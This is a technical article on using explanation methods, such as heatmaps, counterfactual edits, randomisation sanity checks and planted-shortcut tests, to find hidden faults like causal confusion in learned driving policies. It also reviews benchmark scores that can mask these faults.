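# Using explanations to find failures in learned driving policies before deployment

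## Learned driving policies and the failures that test scores hide

A learned driving policy is a neural network that turns sensor data, mostly camera images, into a planned path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. Older self-driving software uses separate programs to detect objects, predict their movement and plan a way around them, so an engineer can inspect what passes from one program to the next. An end-to-end policy learns the whole process from data, and its internal values are unlabeled numbers. Engineers therefore use explanation methods to try to show what a decision depended on. An explanation may be a heatmap over the camera image, an edited version of the scene, a named internal feature or a sentence of reasoning. Engineers can use these explanations to find faults before a policy goes on the road, especially those that its test scores don't reveal.

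### How a policy learns to drive

Most learned driving policies begin by imitation. An expert, usually a human, drives while the car records its sensor data and the driver's actions. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded moment matches what the driver did. The simplest version, called behavioural cloning, requires no formal definition of good driving and no trial and error in traffic. Its well-known weakness is that the recordings contain only situations that followed from the expert's own good decisions. Once the policy drives, its small errors carry the car into situations the expert never got into, and the data may not show how to recover from them.

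Many current planners choose among candidate paths. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes one such planner, DrivoR. An image network condenses the views from four cameras into 64 short vectors. A first decoder combines these with the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command to propose a set of paths. Training corrects only the candidate closest to the human driver's path, which leaves the rest free to cover other options. A second decoder, trained to reproduce the scores of a rule-based scorer, rates every candidate on criteria such as collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The car follows the candidate with the highest total. The planner can therefore fail either by never proposing a safe path or by proposing one and scoring it too low.

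A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a driving policy built on a language model that also takes in images. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Alpamayo works. The language model first writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes. A separate action module then uses the language model's internal activity, including its activity for that text, to refine random noise step by step into acceleration and curvature values, which give the path. The text looks like an explanation of the driving, but it takes separate tests to find out whether the text controls the driving.

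### What the tests measure

In an open-loop test, the policy plans from a moment of recorded driving, and its plan has no effect on what happens next. The traditional measure is displacement error, or L2 error, which is the average distance in metres between the planned positions and the human driver's actual positions over the next one, two or three seconds. It is easy to compute and repeatable, but it counts any departure from the human driver's path as error, even a safe swerve to the left when the driver went right.

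In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it meets next, so braking late leaves a shorter gap a moment later. Bench2Drive, a widely used example, runs 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. Such tests take hours per policy, and simulated streets do not look quite like real ones.

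The NAVSIM benchmark is designed to combine some of the benefits of both. In its first version, the policy produces one four-second plan from a real recorded moment, and the benchmark simulates the car following that plan while other traffic replays its recorded movements. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this as an open-loop test with simulation-based scoring. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, in which surrounding vehicles react to the car. This version then tests the policy again on artificial camera views, rendered in advance from places where the car might be four seconds later. The views nearest to where the first plan ended count most, and the benchmark multiplies the scores from the two stages.

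Each stage uses the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS:

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

The four factors in front of the fraction are penalties for at-fault collisions (NC), leaving the drivable area (DAC), driving in the wrong direction (DDC) and disobeying traffic lights (TLC). The fraction averages progress along the route (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two comfort terms (HC and EC). One full collision brings the score to zero regardless of the other terms. A plan that makes no progress but is otherwise faultless scores 11/16, or about 69%. The benchmark waives a penalty where the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, because crossing into the opposite lane may be the right way past an obstacle. PDMS, the older score for NAVSIM's first version, has the same form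 with fewer terms.

### Three faults to look for

A policy relies on a spurious cue when it responds to something that merely accompanied the right action in the training data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, in which two identical networks learn from the same driving recordings. One sees images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can reach a low training error by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, and a pedestrian ahead does not turn it on. The second network drives better despite having less information, because it has to learn from the pedestrian instead. This failure, in which an imitating policy relies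 on a spurious cue in place of the expert's real reason for acting, is now called causal confusion.

The dashboard light was a thought experiment, but de Haan and his co-authors also trained policies on simple control tasks and Atari games, adding the previous action to the input in one version. In Pong, the policies with this extra information predicted unseen expert moves better but played worse. For driving, they cited another group's results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy with access to the car's past motion had a better validation score than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower means better prediction). When driving in the game, however, it covered little more than half the distance, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38, although the spread around these averages was wide. Past motion carries information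 about past actions, much as the brake light does. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) describe a related symptom called the inertia problem, in which a policy stops, for example at a traffic light, and then stays there.

Neglecting a real hazard is a different fault from relying on a spurious cue: something that should change the policy's plan has no effect on it. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues show VAD, an end-to-end planner that many studies use for comparison, planning a path straight into a stopped vehicle. They suggest that VAD relied on the expectation of continuing forward, in which case a spurious cue caused the neglect. The two faults often occur together in this way, but they call for different searches, because a heatmap or an edited scene can more easily reveal a cue the policy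 uses than one it wrongly ignores.

The last fault is erratic behaviour out of distribution (on inputs unlike the training data). Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, kept VAD's camera images unchanged but set its speed input to 100 metres per second, a value only a broken sensor would produce. VAD's planned positions were then on average 208 metres from the human driver's. The images still showed an ordinary street, but the network did not constrain the plan to fit it.

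### How a blind policy earned a good score

The clearest evidence that scores can hide such faults comes from nuScenes, a collection of about a thousand recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore that was long the usual open-loop test. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network, AD-MLP, that had no cameras. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's recent positions, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. They called the network an impractical toy, but its average displacement error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, which used cameras in addition to this kind of data. AD-MLP's collision rate was slightly worse, 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases among 4,819.

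Part of this success came from the data. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. The command also revealed something about the car's future path, because the benchmark derives it from where the recorded car went over the next three seconds. Li and colleagues removed the past positions, which they thought were an unfair hint, and a network given only the car's current motion and the command still matched VAD, with an error of 0.35 metres.

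They then tested how much VAD used its cameras. With blank images, its object detection collapsed, yet its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. The share of plans that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.47% to 3.71%, so that measure revealed some of the damage. Changing the speed input affected the plan far more. Tang and colleagues found the same in their own version of VAD. When they set the speed to zero, its error rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres, and its scores also fell heavily on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The small change with blank images is stronger evidence of a flaw than the large change with a false speed, because any sound planner needs to know its speed and should change its plan when that value is wrong.

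In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed, degraded and scrambled the camera input of a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model. The model's text prompt also included three seconds of the car's own history. The model's dependence on the images varied with the kind of damage and differed between open-loop and closed-loop tests, which is a reason not to measure that dependence with open-loop tests alone.

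The nuScenes dataset may have been too easy, and *DriveE2E* (2025) gives some support for this. On a more varied set of traffic scenes, AD-MLP had the highest displacement error of the planners compared and failed nearly every closed-loop run. But displacement error is generally a poor guide to closed-loop driving scores. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found no significant relation between the two across seven planners.

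### Driving from memory

The newer scores agree better with closed-loop results. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS on NAVSIM and the driving score on Bench2Drive, though the two scores ranked some planners differently. Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found that a reduced form of EPDMS accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, but those planners used the true positions of surrounding traffic rather than camera images. Eight planners is a small sample, and both results concern the ranking of whole systems, so a score that ranks planners well can still miss a particular fault.

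*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested this by replacing DrivoR's camera input with stored camera features from up to ten other drives that passed within 20 metres of the same spot, most of them recorded weeks earlier or later. These stored features, or memories, hold the road layout, the crosswalks and perhaps how crowded a place tends to be, but they cannot show who is on the road now or whether the light is red. Löwens and colleagues retrained the planner to work from the memories and compared it with the ordinary DrivoR and with a version that had neither cameras nor memories. All three versions still received the car's own motion and the navigation command. Higher scores are better throughout.

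| Test | Cameras | Memories only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 (PDMS) | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2 (EPDMS) | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive (driving score) | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine, with inserted road users (PDMS) | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM (driving score) | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

On both versions of NAVSIM, a policy that could not observe current traffic scored within three points of one that could. Even in the NAVSIM v2 scenes with a red light on the route, the policy without current traffic scored 49.9 and the other scored 50.3. Löwens and colleagues attribute this to the short test and the starting conditions. The recorded car is often already braking when the test starts, which the policy can tell from the car's speed and acceleration. The policy's memory includes the crosswalk or junction ahead, and the policy continues braking. Elsewhere it drives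 cautiously, which over four seconds loses some progress but avoids most collisions.

Most of the closed-loop tests showed a clear difference between the two. Bench2Drive starts each route from a standstill, so the car's initial motion provides no clues, and its routes last far longer than four seconds. RealEngine, a photorealistic simulator, inserts road users who were not in the original recording. The memories did worse there than no scene information at all, although on only 21 tests. The exception was HUGSIM, where the gap stayed small. Its 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes. Running a closed-loop test for longer is evidently not enough to reveal the difference if nothing on the road forces the policy to react.

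The ordinary DrivoR does better on Bench2Drive than the memory-driven policy, a separate policy trained to drive without a current view, which suggests that the ordinary version does use what its cameras show and doesn't ignore traffic. When Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes rose slightly, so it had not simply memorised the test streets. But a policy can score highly on NAVSIM while completely blind to other road users, so a high score cannot rule out that fault. Experiments that edit individual scenes give further reason to distrust leaderboard rank.

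The memory-driven policy also shows what a useful diagnosis looks like, because its defect is known in advance. It has no view of current traffic, so an engineer can predict where it will fail and where it will do well enough, and the Bench2Drive results match those predictions. On routes built around pedestrians and cyclists it scored 28.2 against 64.5 for the camera version, and it ran more red lights. It completed all five routes on which another car merges onto a nearly empty highway, where slowing down every time is good enough. For an ordinary policy nobody knows the defect beforehand, so an explanation has to identify it. An engineer needs a claim that names the condition and the failure and that a closed-loop test can refute, such as "this policy will not brake for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van while the car is moving at a steady speed". A remark like "the heatmap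 looks odd around the parked cars" is too vague for any drive to prove wrong.

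## Choosing an explanation method and testing whether it can be trusted

An explanation is faithful if it shows what influenced a policy's decision, whether or not it looks plausible. A heatmap that highlights a pedestrian looks plausible, but it is unfaithful if the policy braked only because the car was already slowing down. Before using a method to search for faults, an engineer needs to know which faults it could reveal and whether its explanations are faithful for the network being tested.

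### What each method can reveal

Limited access often narrows the choice of method. A company that buys a policy may be able to run it but not inspect its internals. This excludes methods that use gradients (how much the output changes when each input value changes slightly) or internal activity, such as the concept tests and sparse autoencoders in the table. A concept test uses example images to link a named concept, such as "crosswalk", to a pattern of internal activity, then measures how strongly the output responds to that pattern. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the policy's internal activity with a few active features at a time, which are easier to interpret.

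| Method | Access needed | Question it answers | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmap | Gradients | Which pixels would change the plan if they changed slightly? | A hazard the policy ignores |
| Masking heatmap | Outputs only | Which regions change the plan when covered? | Two cues that can each replace the other |
| Counterfactual edit | Outputs, and a tool for editing scenes | Does this one element change the plan? | A cue nobody thought to edit |
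| Concept test | Internal activity, gradients and example images | Does the policy respond to this named concept? | A concept nobody thought to name |
| Sparse autoencoder | Internal activity | What has the network learned to represent? | A cue that the extracted features fail to capture |
| Ranking of training examples | Gradients and training data | Which recordings most influenced this output? | A cue present in nearly all recordings |
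| Written reasoning | The policy's text output | What reason accompanies the plan? | A cue that affects the plan but not the text |
| Comparison with a retrained policy | Retraining | How well can a policy drive without this input? | Reliance specific to the original policy |

The engineer also has to decide which output to explain. An image classifier outputs one score per label. A planner like DrivoR scores each candidate path, and each path consists of many positions. To find out why the car did not brake, an engineer could explain why the chosen path scored higher than a braking path, but only if the planner proposed one.

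### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a test that can quickly rule out a bad method. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a heatmap stays the same after random numbers replace the weights, it cannot be showing what the network learned. The test has four steps:

1. Compute heatmaps for the trained network on a fixed set of images.
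2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values, and compute the heatmaps again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original. A method whose heatmaps hardly change fails.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact, which shows which layers the heatmap depends on. In a companion test, Adebayo and his co-authors trained a second network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. The equivalent for a driving policy would be to train a second policy with each recorded scene paired with the path from a different scene.

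Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network to produce a coarse heatmap. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces gradients back through the network, failed because its heatmaps did not change however much of the network was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no learning. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, so anyone judging by eye would have missed the change, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original almost immediately.

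The result of a randomisation test can depend on how the engineer measures similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one type of heatmap kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, which looks like a clear failure. But the tenth of the image marked as most important overlapped with the original heatmap's top tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would give. The task also matters. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

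*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that engineers can apply the test to any explanation for which they can define a measure of similarity. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method can depend on the weights and still be useless for finding a particular fault. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also stresses this limit.

### Planting a known shortcut

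A stronger test uses a network in which the engineer has planted a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Post hoc methods explain a network after training. In one task, networks estimated age from X-rays of hands, and the researchers added a hospital's text tag to every training image of a child before puberty. The tag became a shortcut, or spurious cue.

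They then had to confirm that the network really used the tag. For this they took images without the tag that the network did not assign to the pre-puberty class, added the tag, and counted how often the answer switched to that class. In symbols, with $f$ the network, $c$ the cue and $j$ the class that went with it in training:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

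They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. Having both kinds let them test whether a method flagged the tag in spurious networks but not in normal ones.

The driving equivalent would put a small mark in the corner of each training frame in which the expert brakes. The score would be the share of scenes in which the policy brakes with the mark but not without it. De Haan and his co-authors did something similar when they added the previous action to a policy's input, but they were studying the failure itself rather than testing an explanation method.

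On the X-rays, the spurious networks' heatmaps highlighted the tag. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.67 for three gradient-based methods and 0.81 for guided backpropagation, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps from the normal networks, which did not use the tag, also had similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. In a dog-breed task, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). An engineer who saw only the spurious network's heatmap would have reached the right conclusion on weak evidence. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, may have scored well because a text tag is full of edges.

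The methods did even worse when the cue was a blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight. Ranking concepts gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps but also failed to reveal the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

### The dispute over unknown shortcuts

In practice, the engineer usually doesn't know what the false cue is and may have no image that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the spurious and normal networks on images without the cue. They concluded that none of the methods reliably revealed the fault. In the concept test, the rankings of the ordinary medical concepts did not differ significantly between the two networks. The heatmaps differed somewhat (three of the four methods had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39), but they could not mark a tag that was not in the image.

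They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who had not been told about possible false cues gave the spurious network a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types. The explanations therefore made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Among participants who had been told, only those using the concept test rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

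Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) showed in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores the earlier study used to measure success have no clear baseline. In a toy task with simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. They proposed training a separate classifier to recognise faulty networks from their explanations. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the explanations probably contain little information about the fault.

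The Explainer Divergence Score is the accuracy with which a classifier can use explanations to tell spurious networks, which have learned to rely on a planted cue, from normal ones. Guessing gives 0.5. The test used three cues (a square, a stripe and random noise), with 100 spurious and 100 normal networks trained to recognise shapes for each. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind and then judged the remaining 30 of each. With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, it scored 0.72 to 0.83 on one set of images and 0.99 to 1.00 on another. Across the two sets, it scored 0.68 to 0.89 with ranked training examples and 0.57 to 0.74 with extracted concepts. On the second set, it could identify the spurious networks from heatmaps almost every time, even when the images neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it, and even though people could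 see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

This answers part of the 2022 criticism. The heatmaps contained evidence of the fault, so the weakness was partly in people's ability to see it. But the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same fault, an advantage that an engineer with a new policy lacks. The cue was unknown only in that nobody pointed it out in the image. Cardozo and colleagues did not show that a detector trained on squares would recognise a network that relies on stripes, which is closer to the engineer's problem. Training 200 driving policies for each suspected cue would also take far more compute than training 200 small shape classifiers.

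### Finding and repairing shortcuts with few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested detection and repair under conditions closer to practice, though again on image classifiers. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each group that broke the false pattern. The usual accuracy figures hid the networks' reliance on that pattern. In one task, a network that was meant to judge the brightness of a small square relied on the background instead. It scored 97.5% on validation images with the same false pattern, but 51.1%, about the same as guessing, on a test set with equal numbers of images from every group.

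For detection, Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes heatmaps for many images and groups images with similar heatmaps, so that an engineer can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. SpRAy separated the images almost perfectly when the cue was background brightness. In portraits where the cue was a watermark's opacity, only 20% of the images it placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. When the cue was the person's gender, it gave no usable grouping. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand after trying many settings. They doubted that someone who did not already know the cue could have done the same.

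On two datasets, SpRAy grouped images by features the researchers had not planned, a black bar across some tissue images in one and the background colour of portraits in the other. They counted this as a failure because it hid the cue they were looking for, but it might have helped an engineer searching for unknown faults. The black bar occurred in only one class, so the network could have relied on it, although nobody tested whether it did.

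They then compared five repairs, giving the true group of each image to all of them except CFKD, which did not need it. The last column averages the reported results over nine training sets, weighting every group of images equally within each set.

| Repair | What it does | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.7% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8% |
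| Group DRO | Retrains with more weight on groups the network gets wrong | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's pattern from the internal activity | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for responding to that pattern | 78.9% |
| CFKD | Adds edited images that change the cue but not the right answer | 84.1% |

CFKD (Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation) edits images until the network's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit has revealed a false cue, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The method performed best on six of the nine datasets but gave no improvement on one set of tissue images. In the experiment, a network trained on balanced data replaced the expert, and a real project may not have such a network. The other methods usually did worse when they used SpRAy's groups.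 The comparison also put Deep Feature Reweighting at a disadvantage, because it had only 32 training images in most tasks.

### Tests on driving networks

Most of these results come from networks that assign one label to one image. A driving policy also takes in speed and recent motion, so the false cue it relies on may not be visible in the image. Its output is a path, which can change slightly in many ways, and its actions affect what it sees next, which no classifier test reproduces. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) came one step closer to driving by applying the randomisation tests to networks that locate objects. Work on driving has sometimes relied on the older results. In *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*, Chalom (2024) applied Grad-CAM to six steering networks and cited the 2018 tests as validation. Chalom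 did include two deliberately simple networks as controls. Both drove poorly outside their training data, and the summary of their heatmaps showed almost no response to the scene.

Some studies have measured faithfulness directly on driving networks, usually by masking, which means covering the regions that a heatmap ranks highest and checking how far the output moves. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained three small networks on 500 two-frame clips to predict whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. They compared three pixel-based heatmaps with a method that covers whole objects, such as a car or a traffic light, and records how the output changes. The object method scored best on all three networks, by 1.1 to 5.2 points out of 100. Five licensed drivers also found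 its heatmaps more convincing. But the object method has an obvious advantage in a masking test, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because it already ranks objects by the effect of covering them.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, worked with three full planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, each using six cameras. Their method divides the images into regions and searches for a set $S$ that is both sufficient and necessary for the plan:

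$$F_{\text{suf}}(S) = -\lVert \hat{y}(S) - \hat{y} \rVert_2 \qquad F_{\text{nec}}(S) = \lVert \hat{y}(V \setminus S) - \hat{y} \rVert_2$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the plan from the full images, $\hat{y}(S)$ the plan when only the regions in $S$ are visible, and $\hat{y}(V \setminus S)$ the plan when only those regions are covered. The methods were compared using two tests. Insertion reveals regions from most to least important, and deletion removes them in the same order. A faithful ranking should restore the plan quickly under insertion and disrupt it quickly under deletion.

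| Method, on BridgeAD | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE (covers random regions) | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| EAGLE (fuller search) | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |

The order was similar on the other planners. On UniAD, EAGLE took about 106 minutes per scene, so an engineer could use it on selected failures but hardly on a whole test set. These scores favour the two search methods because the search optimises nearly what the test measures. Zhang's test favoured objects for much the same reason. Covered images also look unlike anything in the training data, and the plan may change for that reason alone.

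Camera heatmaps can also mislead because they divide importance among parts of the image even if the image as a whole hardly matters. A heatmap for a planner like VAD, which depends little on its cameras, could rank every image region correctly and still omit the speed input that largely determines the plan.

Tests with a known fault are rarer in driving. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) studied a steering network and two networks that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. Its method changes an image as little as possible until the output shifts by a set amount, then maps the pixels that had to change. The method detected a planted dependence that comparing outputs missed. Safaei and colleagues then used it to check whether networks rely on the same evidence in real and synthetic images, and found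 that similar outputs were a poor guide to similar maps. On scenes that the image generators had not been trained on, the rank correlations between output similarity and map similarity were all within 0.08 of zero. However, noisy maps could produce the same result. When Safaei and colleagues tried a second explanation method, the two methods agreed well for the drivable area but not for steering or lane lines. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) also used synthetic shortcuts to test its audit method, CADET.

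Showing that an explanation is faithful does not show that it makes a car safer. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), a survey, found that researchers had generally studied safety and explainability separately.

### A procedure for accepting a method

These results support a short series of checks, which an engineer should run on the policy under test or on a smaller one of the same design:

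1. Write down the suspected type of fault and the exact output to explain. Blank the cameras and alter the speed input separately, to see which of them the plan depends on.
2. Randomise the weights layer by layer. Reject the method if its explanations hardly change, using at least two measures of similarity.
3. Train some policies with a planted cue and some without. Include a cue with no clear outline, such as haze, and one that is not visual, such as past motion. Confirm by adding the cue to new scenes that the first group uses it and the second does not.
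4. Show the explanations to engineers who do not know the cue or which policies have it. Record how often they find the fault and how often they raise a false alarm.
5. Run a masking test with randomly chosen regions of the same size as a baseline. Give it little weight if the method itself works by masking.
6. Accept the method only for the kinds of cue it revealed in steps 3 and 4. If it finds nothing in a new policy, count that as evidence only against those kinds.

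## Using heatmaps to group failures and predict new ones

Engineers use heatmaps of driving policies in three ways. They inspect the heatmap for a frame in which the policy made a known error, hoping to see what caused it. They use software to sort the heatmaps of many failures into groups, each of which may have a common cause. They also build monitors that use heatmaps to give warnings while the car is driving. For the two automated uses, early studies favoured heatmaps, but later comparisons mostly favoured methods that don't need them.

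### Computing a heatmap for a driving policy

The simplest case is a network $f$ that turns one camera image $x$ into one steering angle. A plain gradient heatmap shows how sensitive the angle is to each pixel, but gradients fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, so the map looks speckled. A method called SmoothGrad averages out the fluctuations:

1. Make $n$ copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
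2. Run the network on every copy and compute the gradient of the steering angle for each pixel.
3. Average the $n$ gradients for each pixel.
4. Display the averages as colours, with red for the largest values and blue for the smallest.

In symbols, with $\epsilon_i$ as the noise in copy $i$:

$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon_i)}{\partial x}$$

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, used 20 copies and a noise level of 20% for a steering network.

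For a planner, the engineer computes the gradient of one chosen output, such as the car's sideways position after two seconds. Choosing a different output can give a different heatmap for the same frame, because the pixels that affect steering may not be the ones that affect braking.

Attention maps come from inside the network. Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, describe the usual arrangement. Early layers turn the scene into a grid of feature vectors, with one vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ for each location. The network then computes a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 for each location, with all the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted vectors:

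$$\mathbf{a}_i = \alpha_i \mathbf{f}_i$$

Training adjusts these weights along with the rest of the network, and the attention map is a picture of them. The weights are part of the computation that produces the plan, whereas SmoothGrad is a separate analysis of the finished network. But a large weight does not guarantee a large effect on the plan, because later layers may make little use of that location. The vector at one location may also contain information that early layers mixed in from other parts of the scene.

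In 2016, NVIDIA researchers published VisualBackProp, an early heatmap method for driving, to use on the company's steering network, PilotNet. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) describe how it works in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*. The method averages the activity maps in each image-processing layer. Starting with the last layer, it enlarges the average and multiplies it by the average from the layer before, repeating this until the map is as large as the image. The map shows which areas of the image activated these layers, but the method doesn't measure their effect on the steering angle, so some of those areas may have had no influence on the steering.

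Kim and Bansal at Waymo wanted attention maps that highlight only a few things. Their planner worked from a top-down drawing of the scene instead of camera images. Ordinary attention highlighted almost everything that could matter and made the planner less accurate. So they passed the weighted features through a narrow bottleneck, which gave much sparser maps and slightly better accuracy than the original planner. To keep that accuracy, they also gave the planner direct access to dense information such as lane geometry. The attention map does not cover this direct input, so it can omit something that strongly affects the plan.

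Attention remains a common source of heatmaps. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023) derived them from the raw attention of a multi-camera object detector, which took less computation than gradient-based methods. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) added a term to the training objective that guides a policy's attention, aiming to improve its driving and make its maps more intuitive. A policy trained this way should produce sensible-looking maps, so an engineer needs other evidence that it drives sensibly.

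### Inspecting frames with known errors

To inspect a known error, the engineer compares the heatmap for the frame where it occurred with one for a similar frame in which the policy was right. Stocco and colleagues show such a pair for a steering network trained in sunny weather. In normal driving, the heatmap has two bright clusters along the edges of the lane. A few seconds before the car left the road in unfamiliar conditions, much of the brightness had moved to the background. This suggests that something in the background was affecting the steering, which the engineer can then test.

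The heatmap shows where the network was sensitive, but not why. The network might have treated a background feature as the edge of the road, or it might have become sensitive to almost everything once the real edges were hard to see. The first problem calls for searching for that feature, and the second for more training data from such conditions.

At some intersections, Kim and Bansal's attention maps gave little weight to the oncoming lanes, which a driver should check before turning. The researchers could not tell whether the planner had neglected those lanes or the map had failed to show that it was using them. Only neglect would be a dangerous fault in the planner. A faint area on a heatmap therefore does not prove that the planner is neglecting a hazard, but it is a reason to test for that.

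A heatmap can also look sensible when the plan is wrong. Mohseni and colleagues found that their version of PilotNet made its largest errors at intersections and on sharp turns. They suggested this was because the network received no navigation data, so it had no information about which road to take. A heatmap at such a junction could correctly highlight the edges of every road, but it could not show the missing route instruction, which was never part of the input. Similarly, a bright patch on a cyclist shows that the cyclist's pixels affect the plan, but the planned path may still pass too close.

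Inspecting frames one at a time also takes too long for large tests. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023), one steering network failed on 7,169 of 45,406 test images. At a minute per image, an engineer would need about 120 hours to inspect the failures and might still overlook a cause that appears in only a few of them.

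### Grouping failures by their heatmaps

HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) reduces this work by grouping failures automatically. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed it with IEE, a supplier of car sensing systems, and described it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). They reasoned that images that cause errors for the same reason should produce similar heatmaps inside the network.

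HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides its value among the neurons that contributed to it, layer by layer back towards the image. A neuron $i$ receives relevance from each neuron $l$ in the next layer according to its share of the contributions to $l$:

$$R_i = \sum_l \frac{z_{il}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'l}} R_l$$

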